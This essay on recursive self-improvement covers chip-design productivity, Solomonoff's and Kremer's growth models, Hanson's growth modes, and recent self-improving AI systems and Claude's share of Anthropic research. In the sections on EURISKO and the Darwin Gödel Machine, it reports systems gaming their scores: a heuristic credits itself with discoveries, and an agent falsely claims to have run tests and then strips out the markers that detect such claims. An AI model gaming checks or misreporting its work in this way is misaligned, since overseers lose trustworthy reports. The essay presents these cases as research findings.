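So software that did more of the designing accounts for a factor of about five. Most of the gain came from reusing existing designs, though reuse also depends on software to store and connect the blocks. The whole series is rough, since a Japanese estimate for 1999 was at least six times as high. But a fivefold gain over 21 years is modest, given that the computers running the tools improved more than a thousandfold.

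Even the 300-fold rise did not keep up with the number of transistors, which grows about 1,450-fold over the same 21 years if it doubles every two years. In 1997 the industry consortium SEMATECH warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year and design capability by only about 20%, which would have left more and more transistors that designers had no time to use. Foster (2013) reports in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* that the industry never felt the effects. However, Kahng, Lee and Li show in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* that each new manufacturing process since 2007 had allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, while leading processors had fitted only about 1.6 times as many.

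The new design tools did very little to shorten projects, because designers used the time they saved to make larger chips. The head of Intel's microprocessor division wanted a new processor every two years, and thought only new tools could maintain that pace as the chips grew.

### Solomonoff's calculation

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, asked what would happen if computers supplied the researchers as well as the tools. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives his idea in its simplest form. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and that AI researchers running on the newest computers do all the work. As in Yudkowsky's later calculation with engineers who run on their own chips, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The total is

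2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings.

The original is more careful, because somebody has to buy the researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be yearly spending on AI researchers. *R* is 1 if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Then

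d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first equation says that the community grows faster as computers get cheaper. The second says that computers get cheaper faster as the community grows, and *A* is ln 2/4, or about 0.173, to match the four-year trend. The second can also be written d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Multiplying both sides by *R* and replacing *Rx* with d*c*/d*t* gives *R* d*x*/d*t* = *Ac* d*c*/d*t*, which integrates to *R*(*x* − 1) = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Putting that back into the first equation leaves

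d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Growth now depends on the square of the community's size, and a quantity that grows this way becomes infinite in a finite time, however little anyone spends. Solomonoff put that time at 4.6 years for *R* = 1, 11.1 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes it less than five times as long.

He thought the middle case realistic. Ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost about $100 million by around 2025, and he imagined people spending another $10 million a year. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He did not expect an actual infinity, which he thought meant only that the equations had stopped being valid.

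### Why the doublings did not speed up

Chip designers used ever faster computers in their work for half a century without anything like this happening. One popular explanation is that the research kept getting harder, and the evidence supports the claim that it did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) added up research spending by 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to an eighteenth of what it had been.

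Research rises however it is counted, but the size of the rise depends on whose research is included. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give factors from 8 to 26, and counting Intel's research alone gives 347, though Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also warn that missing some early research would exaggerate the rise.

There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years. An 18-fold rise in research spread over them means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before (1.144^21.5 ≈ 18). If firms had held research at its 1971 level, and difficulty depended only on how advanced chips already were, the industry would have managed ten or eleven doublings by 2014, about half the actual number.

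But a 14% increase is small compared with a doubling of the researchers' speed. If Solomonoff's researchers needed 14% more work for each step while thinking twice as fast, each step would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. Harder ideas would have delayed the explosion only slightly, moving its limit from 4 years to 4.7.

| Who does the research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings |
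|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A growing number of people, as in history | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 years |
| AI running on the chips | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| The same, with research 14% harder each time | 2 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus three months to make each chip | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 7.2 |

History stayed in the top row because the researchers were people. Doubling chip density made their simulations faster and their software more capable, but it did not make them think twice as fast or double their number. The industry had to hire the extra researchers, and worldwide sales of computers paid for them.

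The 14% is probably too low for AI researchers, though, because it already includes all the help that people got from computers. At every doubling, human engineers got machines that were faster relative to their own thinking. For researchers who sped up along with their machines, a simulation would seem to take just as long as before. Chip research also involves laboratories and production equipment, which don't speed up when the researchers do.

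More computing power also may not produce proportionally more research. Extra transistors may provide more researchers rather than faster ones, and Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because people duplicate one another's work. Solomonoff expected the opposite, because he thought human scientists lose a great deal by communicating through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information. The history of chips can't settle the question, because all the researchers in it were human.

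The bottom row of the table assumes that part of the cycle can't shrink below three months, based on ITRS's statement that manufacturing takes weeks. Any minimum generation time prevents the doublings from piling up at a single date. With a three-month minimum, they settle down to one every three months, which would still be eight times as fast as Moore's law. Fabrication delays therefore rule out Solomonoff's infinity but not a very large speed-up. The minimum is much longer for a new manufacturing process, which needs new equipment and often a new factory.

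### A compiler that compiles itself

Software can be improved without a factory. A compiler can process its own code in minutes, so if short cycles were enough for runaway self-improvement, compilers should have achieved it decades ago. An ordinary compiler gains nothing after the first pass, because the faster version makes the same choices as the slower one. Yudkowsky considered a more promising kind, which always has more possible optimizations than it has time to try, so running faster lets it try more of them.

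Say the first pass makes it 20% faster. It now gets 20% more done before the deadline, so on the next pass it finds 1.2 × 20% = 24% worth of improvements over the original. The pass after that finds 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%. The gain *k* here is 0.2, so the process stops at 1/(1 − *k*) = 1.25 times the original speed. Yudkowsky called even this unrealistically generous, because it assumes that the hundredth optimization is as easy to find as the first.

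Human research on compilers offers a comparison. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, as a gloomy counterpart to Moore's law, that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reprints the test he suggested, which is to run a set of programs with the compiler's optimizations on and then off. The ratio of the two speeds is the total gain from optimization research. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about four after 36 years of work, which is two doublings.

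Doubling in 18 years is about 4% a year. At that rate, the 25% gain from Yudkowsky's compiler equals a little under six years of human research. Most of that gain comes from the first pass, which any optimizing compiler could do. The self-improving part, which raises the gain from 20% to 25%, equals about one year of research. Over the same 18 years, chips become 512 times as dense if their density doubles every two years, as in Moore's law.

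Proebsting's estimate measures only how fast the finished programs run, which leaves out most of what compilers are for. Compilers let people write programs, including new compilers, in languages far easier to use than machine code. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) quotes Proebsting's own suggestion that researchers turn from optimization to making programmers more productive. The fully automated part of the loop added little, and the larger benefit came from helping programmers do their work.

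### AI as a chip designer

AI could change this by taking over some of the decisions. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in Nature in 2021, in "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design". AlphaChip handles one step, deciding where to put the large blocks of memory in a section of a chip. It places the blocks one at a time. Other software then fills in the small gates, and AlphaChip receives a score based mainly on the length and crowding of the wires. After training on many sections, it does better on new ones.

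Google reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those its engineers took months to make. The company has used it for several generations of its Tensor Processing Units, the chips it uses to train AI. An AI program has therefore helped lay out the hardware for later AI programs, which is a very small-scale version of the loop Solomonoff had in mind.

Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beat the alternatives. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as well as it could and tested it on public designs. Commercial software and simulated annealing, the method Intel had used on the 386, generally did better. Kahng had written a favourable commentary when the paper came out, and Nature withdrew the commentary in 2023. Google's team answered that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier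 chips and used far less computing power, so it had not tested AlphaChip at all. Another critic, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, argued that the original comparisons were too weak to support the claims. Nature investigated, let the paper stand and published an addendum with further details in 2024.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works on real chips, but weaker evidence that it works better than a well-tuned rival, because outsiders can't run the comparison on Google's own designs. The dispute matters less for self-improvement than its intensity suggests, because even on Google's figures, AlphaChip's advantage is about what one to three years of ordinary software updates had delivered. Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts had wires about 3 to 6% shorter than its engineers' layouts. Kahng and colleagues had earlier compared successive versions of a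 leading commercial layout program on three small designs, and found that the 2010 version's layouts needed 13% more wire and used 9% more power than the 2015 version's.

AI has also spread through commercial design software, mostly in a supporting role. Layout programs have many settings, and engineers used to find good ones by repeated trial runs. Kahng and colleagues described a plan to predict the results with machine learning instead, as part of a US military research programme that aimed to cut the design time of complex chips from 130 weeks to 30. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of design software, began selling an AI tool that searches for good settings in 2020, and reported in early 2023 that customers had used it on 100 commercial designs. AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, went further by simplifying a circuit itself.

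As late as August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* listed better chip designs among the things AI could contribute to its own improvement, but its examples of what AI had already contributed came from software. Chip design may catch up quickly, because a chip begins as an RTL description, which is a kind of code, and AI agents now write a great deal of code. Checking the design will probably be harder to hand over to AI, because fixing a mistake in a finished chip means making new masks and waiting for another batch, whereas a program can be updated. Such mistakes can be expensive, as Intel found when the Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to a few divisions.

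### Closure, gain and generation time in chip design

Closure looks extremely high by one measure. If the 2011 chip would have taken 12,000 designer-years with 1990 methods and took 41, then software and reused designs supplied more than 99% of the work. But people still set the pace, because they made nearly all the decisions and attempted something larger whenever the tools improved. A high share of automated work is therefore poor evidence that a loop is about to run by itself. Closure was higher than in toolmaking, since a lathe did nothing like logic synthesis, but engineers were just as necessary.

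The gain was below 1. Even with the best tools available at each date, a constant number of researchers could not have kept chips improving at a constant rate, and with no researchers there would have been no new chips. For the compiler, the only case here that ran without people, the gain was about 0.2 even on generous assumptions. These figures are for loops that did not include the designer's mind. If it is included, the same record gives the third row of the table above, where ten doublings take less than five years.

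Each generation took a few years. The 486 followed the 386, which Intel's engineers came to use to develop it, by four years, and the Pentium followed four years later. Design took most of that time. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors gives months or years for design and checking, with great uncertainty, and weeks for manufacturing, with little uncertainty. If a chip takes 130 weeks to design and 13 to make, cutting the design time to 30 weeks shortens the cycle from 143 weeks to 43, making it about three times as fast. Eliminating design time entirely would make the cycle eleven times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from faster manufacturing.

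## Are science and the economy already improving themselves?

The chip industry kept up its pace by hiring more researchers, whom the rest of the economy had fed and educated. The world economy has no outside source of researchers, so it has to produce its own. For most of history, better technology such as improved crops and tools kept more people alive, and more people had more ideas. If this loop counts as recursive self-improvement, then recursive self-improvement is thousands of years old.

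### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, made a well-known case for this view in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". His website summarizes the essay as arguing that people who believe in an explosion misunderstand both intelligence and self-improving systems.

He argues that most of people's ability to solve problems lies outside their brains, in language, books, mathematics, computers and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. Designing AI also depends mostly on these outside aids, which people have long used to make better ones. A better brain would be one more improvement to this existing process of self-improvement.

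He also argues that such loops don't explode. Robots help to make better robots, empires use conquests to pay for larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits, but growth in one part always runs into limits in another. In science, more knowledge means longer training and narrower specialities. Chollet wrote in *The Singularity is not coming* in 2012 that making an impact in a given field gets exponentially harder. Physicists had made the big discoveries of quantum physics by 1930, for example. Resources for science have grown exponentially, yet he sees about as much progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

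Yudkowsky answers Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grants that self-improving systems are everywhere if any positive feedback loop counts, but argues that this doesn't show they are slow or safe, since a nuclear bomb also contains such a loop. He also points out that world output has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. As in 2013, he broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly but blames the way people organize it.

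Part of this dispute is about units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by their ratings, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed unit for the importance of a discovery. People are easier to count, at least in principle, and the most detailed test of the old loop uses population.

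### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combines three assumptions to describe the loop in equations, which he compares with a million years of population estimates.

The first is that land is limited. If *A* is the level of technology and *p* the population, output is

*Y* = *A* × *p*^(2/3).

The exponent is Kremer's rough estimate. It means that twice as many people on the same land produce only about 1.6 times as much. Income per person, *Y*/*p*, therefore equals *A*/*p*^(1/3) and falls as the population grows.

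The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Income can stay constant only if *p*^(1/3) rises in proportion to *A*, so population is proportional to *A*³. A 10% improvement in technology therefore ends up supporting 33% more people at the same income. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a set of notes for an economic history course, describes the years from 5000 BC to AD 1500 in the same way, with better technology leading to more people rather than better lives.

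The third assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, regardless of population size. An idea takes the same work to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population gets more ideas that everyone can use. Technology therefore grows at a rate of *gp*, where *g* is the research productivity of one person.

Because population is proportional to *A*³, it grows three times as fast as technology:

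(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = 3*gp*.

So a population twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from *p*₀, the solution is

*p* = 1/(1/*p*₀ − 3*gt*),

which becomes infinite at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's calculation for computers. In Kremer's model, however, every researcher is an ordinary person whose ability never changes.

### A million years of population growth

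Kremer found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table's last column applies that rule to each date.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year over the next period | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
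| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works well from 1500 to 1960 but badly in early farming times, when the population grew about thirteen times as fast as the rule predicts. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to early growth. Growth was also interrupted for long periods. The world's population did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded China, and it shrank in the fourteenth, when the Black Death killed a third of Europe.

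The early figures are also very uncertain. Researchers often estimate prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people lived in by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Such estimates rise whenever people move into empty land, even if nobody has invented anything. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled long-run growth said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. Still, nobody doubts that growth was extremely slow in the Stone Age and much faster by 1900.

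Three electrical engineers, led by Heinz von Foerster, had fitted a similar curve in 1960. They extended it until it reached an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, presumably as a joke. World population stopped following the curve decades before that date.

### Regions cut off from one another

A rising curve could have many causes, so Kremer also looked for places where the same process had run separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The regions had similar technology then, and the larger ones presumably had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology before European ships reconnected them.

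| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. A very small population may lose ideas faster than it produces new ones, so the loop may need a minimum population to keep going.

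If population had no effect on technology, the chance of four regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of climate and more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. Kremer's equations also fit the sizes of the gaps poorly. They match the observed density in Europe, Asia and Africa only if the feedback is about six times as strong as in the world population data, and they then predict only about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The comparison is good evidence that population mattered but weak evidence for the exact equation.

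### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes much the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them. It uses estimates of total world output. The estimates for premodern times come mostly from the population figures, so they are not an independent check on Kremer's data.

| Growth mode | Time for the mode to double | When it became dominant |
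|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson thinks each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Such parts usually slow down when the rest of the economy limits them, as Chollet would expect. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that the whole economy speeds up to match it. This may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

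For the industrial mode, he suggests the fast-growing part was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Chollet would dispute that measure. He says in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, that counts of published papers reflect how many people work in science and so measure the resources it uses.

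Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has two or three, which makes the closer fit less impressive. Recent growth also counts against the model, which implies that in 2020, halfway through the change to the industrial mode, the economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years and still speeding up. According to Open Philanthropy, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which took about 19 years.

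Hanson then asked how fast a further mode might be. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. The dates he considered for its arrival ranged from 1976 to 2120, which shows how little a handful of past changes can reveal about timing. Hanson and Chollet both think AI would continue a very old process, but Chollet concludes that progress will remain gradual, while Hanson concludes that it could speed up more than a hundredfold, because that has happened before.

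### Why the acceleration ended

Kremer's simple model assumes that the population responds to better technology at once, but people need time to have and raise children. When technology improved by 0.1% a year, the population had to grow by only 0.3% a year to use up the gains. At 1% a year, the population would have had to grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, which was too slow to use up the gains, so income per person rose.

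Higher incomes then weakened the loop further. Extra income had raised population growth in poor societies, partly because fewer people died, but in rich ones it went with lower birth rates. Kremer cites several explanations, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and that parents choose to have fewer children and educate them for longer. Population growth slowed to 1.8% a year in the 1980s and has fallen further since.

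A more general version of the model shows how much this matters. The economist Charles Jones proposed that new ideas may get easier or harder to find as technology advances. Kremer combined this with the historical data and a few round figures for modern growth, and his estimates give

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *p*^1.2 × *A*^0.4.

The speed of progress is proportional to *A* raised to the returns exponent, *r*, which includes every indirect effect of *A*. Growth is faster than exponential if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. While population was proportional to *A*³, *r* was 3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 4. If population stays constant, only the direct effect remains and *r* is 0.4.

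So the same equation describes runaway growth and steadily slowing growth, depending on whether ideas still lead to more people. In the intermediate case, where the population grows at a constant rate for other reasons, technology grows at 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 2 times that rate. Countries can delay a slowdown by having a larger share of their people do research, as the chip industry did, but that share can't exceed 100%.

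### Same brains, faster growth

Yudkowsky replies that the human brain was a protected level, one that this progress left unchanged, so history shows only what happens when the improver stays the same. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, AI would progress perhaps fifty times as fast, since experiments would still take time. He concludes that the speed of human thought does hold research back.

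The historical pattern partly supports him, but it also shows that growth can speed up enormously without any improvement in the brain. The yearly growth rate of the population rose about 450-fold between 10,000 BC and the 1960s, while brains stayed essentially the same. Kremer's model reproduces most of the rise with research productivity per person held constant, because the number of people increased.

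Another possibility is that existing knowledge helped produce new knowledge, without any need for more people. Catalini's *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* describes progress as the recombination of ideas, so every invention adds to the combinations available to the next inventor. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Ninth-century scholars writing in Arabic, for example, could draw on Greek geometry, Persian astronomy and Indian arithmetic, and al-Khwarizmi developed algebra from them.

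Kremer tested an extreme version of this idea, in which population has no effect on technological growth. In that version, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level to match the long acceleration. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing close to that happened. Recombination may well have helped, but it was too weak to sustain the acceleration once population growth slowed.

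Because the human brain stayed the same, each person could contribute only so much, and it took billions of people to produce growth of a few per cent a year. The acceleration stopped because human reproduction limited how fast the number of brains could rise. If people had been able and willing to double their numbers every year, growth could have kept speeding up for longer with the same brains.

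### How strong was the loop?

Closure was almost complete because people, with their tools and knowledge, did nearly all the work of producing more of all three. Land, sunlight and natural resources came from outside but played no part in design.

The gain was above 1 over long periods, which is not clearly true of any of the other precedents. If population is a fair guide to knowledge, one can estimate the gain by dividing what each generation added by what the previous one added. With 25-year generations, the ratio was about 1.001 between 10,000 and 5000 BC, 1.01 in the first two centuries AD, 1.15 in the early nineteenth century and 1.65 at the growth rate of the 1960s. The earliest figure is close to the 1.0006 of Fermi's pile, but doubling took about 15,000 years rather than the pile's two minutes because human generations are so much longer than neutron generations. The gain fell to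 1 or below in bad centuries, so progress was steady only when averaged over millennia.

This is strong evidence against the claim that self-improving loops always fizzle out. It is weaker evidence about how fast an AI loop would run, because each new human researcher takes about two decades to reach working age and has to learn everything from the beginning, however much their parents know. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, and that machines able to replace human labour might remove this limit. A developer that has trained an AI model can make another copy, with everything the model has learned, as soon as it has the chips to run one.

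Yudkowsky also uses the board game Go to argue that machines need not depend on accumulated human knowledge. Human masters learn from other masters and a huge store of past games. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, started with none of this knowledge and surpassed all of them after three days of playing against itself. But most research doesn't have an outcome as clear as winning a game of Go.

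Copies may also be worth less than an equal number of different people. Kremer's third assumption holds best when people try different things, so that one finds what the others missed. A million copies of one model may keep producing the same ideas and mistakes. Large groups of people are inefficient too. Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online.

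Human researchers and AI differ most clearly in how their numbers respond to rising incomes. Richer parents had fewer children, which cut the link between better technology and more researchers. A company whose AI earns more than it costs has a reason to run more copies, so higher income could strengthen that link for AI until chips or electricity ran short.

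## How far does AI now improve AI?

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could change the rules it used to find new rules. At first it could change any of its rules, but it still stopped finding improvements.

Lenat wrote Eurisko to fix a fault in his 1976 program AM. AM started with about a hundred ideas from set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new ideas out of old ones. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. When AM looked for numbers with very few divisors, it rediscovered the primes. But its heuristics suited sets better than numbers, and it had no way to write new ones, so it eventually stopped making discoveries.

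In EURISKO, Lenat stored each heuristic the same way as any other idea, as a record of when to use it, what it did and how valuable it had proved. A heuristic could therefore work on other heuristics, or on itself. For example, if one had run often but rarely produced anything useful, another could write a narrower version of it.

EURISKO is best known for winning a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. After thousands of simulated battles, the program had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armed. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again. They then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat kept entering, so he stopped. He had gone through the program's results every morning and thrown out the bad ideas, and he claimed 60% of the credit for the first win.

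EURISKO was the first well-known program with no level protected from its own changes. One of its new heuristics quickly earned nearly the highest possible value. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he wrote, he eventually kept the scores accurate by making a small part of the program impossible for them to modify.

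In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why both programs had worked. AM's ideas were very short programs in Lisp, a language that suits mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. As these programs grew longer, nearly every change produced nonsense. Lenat got EURISKO going by splitting each heuristic into many small parts that could safely be changed separately. In evolutionary terms, he raised the share of mutations that were useful. EURISKO could not do this itself for a new subject, so it stopped whenever it had exhausted the ideas that Lenat's format made easy to find. Lenat concluded that programs needed far more general knowledge, and he spent most of the rest of his career entering it by hand.

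### Programs that rewrite their own code

Language models have much of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. They have learned which changes make sense from an enormous amount of code, so a far larger share of their edits work.

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests its changes instead. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that lets the model read files, edit them and try again after a failure. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it records of tasks it failed. The agent then rewrites its code, and the new version joins the archive if it works.

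After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second coding test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the system with a fixed rewriter, or without the archive, did worse.

One agent also gamed its score, as EURISKO had. The model sometimes claimed to have run tests it hadn't run, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

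Keeping the language model frozen limited the gains. Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself* that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in about two years. Training better models therefore achieved more than rewriting the code around an old one.

Later work examined whether agents were getting better at improving themselves. In October 2025, Schmidhuber's group found that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the part of themselves that proposes changes. These agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own progress, and such additions also helped on a different kind of task. The agents had improved their method of improving themselves, though the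 language model and the tests again stayed the same.

### Programs that improve AI training

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, has simplified a chip circuit and improved the training of a language model. A person gives it a starting program and an automatic way to score new versions. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each result, and the best versions become examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

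AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so Gemini slightly sped up the training of its successor. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of the time a calculation takes, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress saves another 1% in a little over three days. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

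Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, built a much smaller loop in March 2026. In his "autoresearch", a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model makes fewer errors. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But the agent was training a much weaker model than the one it ran on, so it didn't get better at research.

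Newer models are better at this kind of work. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI and asks them to make the program run faster without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person can make it 4 times as fast in four to eight hours, so the starting program is far from efficient. Gains this large would be much harder to find in code that experts have spent years improving.

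| Program | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its ideas and most of its heuristics | The format, and a protected part added later |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model | The model, the tests and the rule for picking agents |
| Hyperagents | The same, including how agents propose changes | The model and the tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Any program with an automatic score | The scoring, and Gemini during each run |
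| Autoresearch | A small model's training program | The agent's own model, the score and the five-minute limit |
| TTT-Discover | A language model's parameters | The training method and the score |

TTT-Discover, which researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere published in January 2026, changes the language model itself by continuing to train it on its own attempts at a single problem. This has produced faster code for graphics chips and better answers to several mathematical problems. But the training aims for one excellent solution and doesn't make the model a better researcher in general.

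### What Claude does at Anthropic

AI companies replace their language models every few months, and the models now help build their replacements. Anthropic, which provides the most detailed figures, says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code in early 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company put the share for September at over 90%.

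A second measure covers research as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish how much of its AI research and development Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then rated AI's role in it from no involvement to full autonomy.

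By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL, adds that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

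Neither share measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did the 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would take 74% as long as before, so research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true figure is probably higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, mostly for small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI now writes 90% of her code, but if each of its lines is worth a twentieth as much as one of hers, her total output is worth only 1.45 times as much as before. A writer on Redwood Research's blog made the same argument and guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive.

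### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has found such gains hard to measure by experiment, because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

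Redwood Research's guess can be compared with a calculation by Thomas Kwa of METR. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula for work that needs two inputs:

researcher's output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1−*β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* is one half and only code has increased, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8 = 2.8 times as productive.

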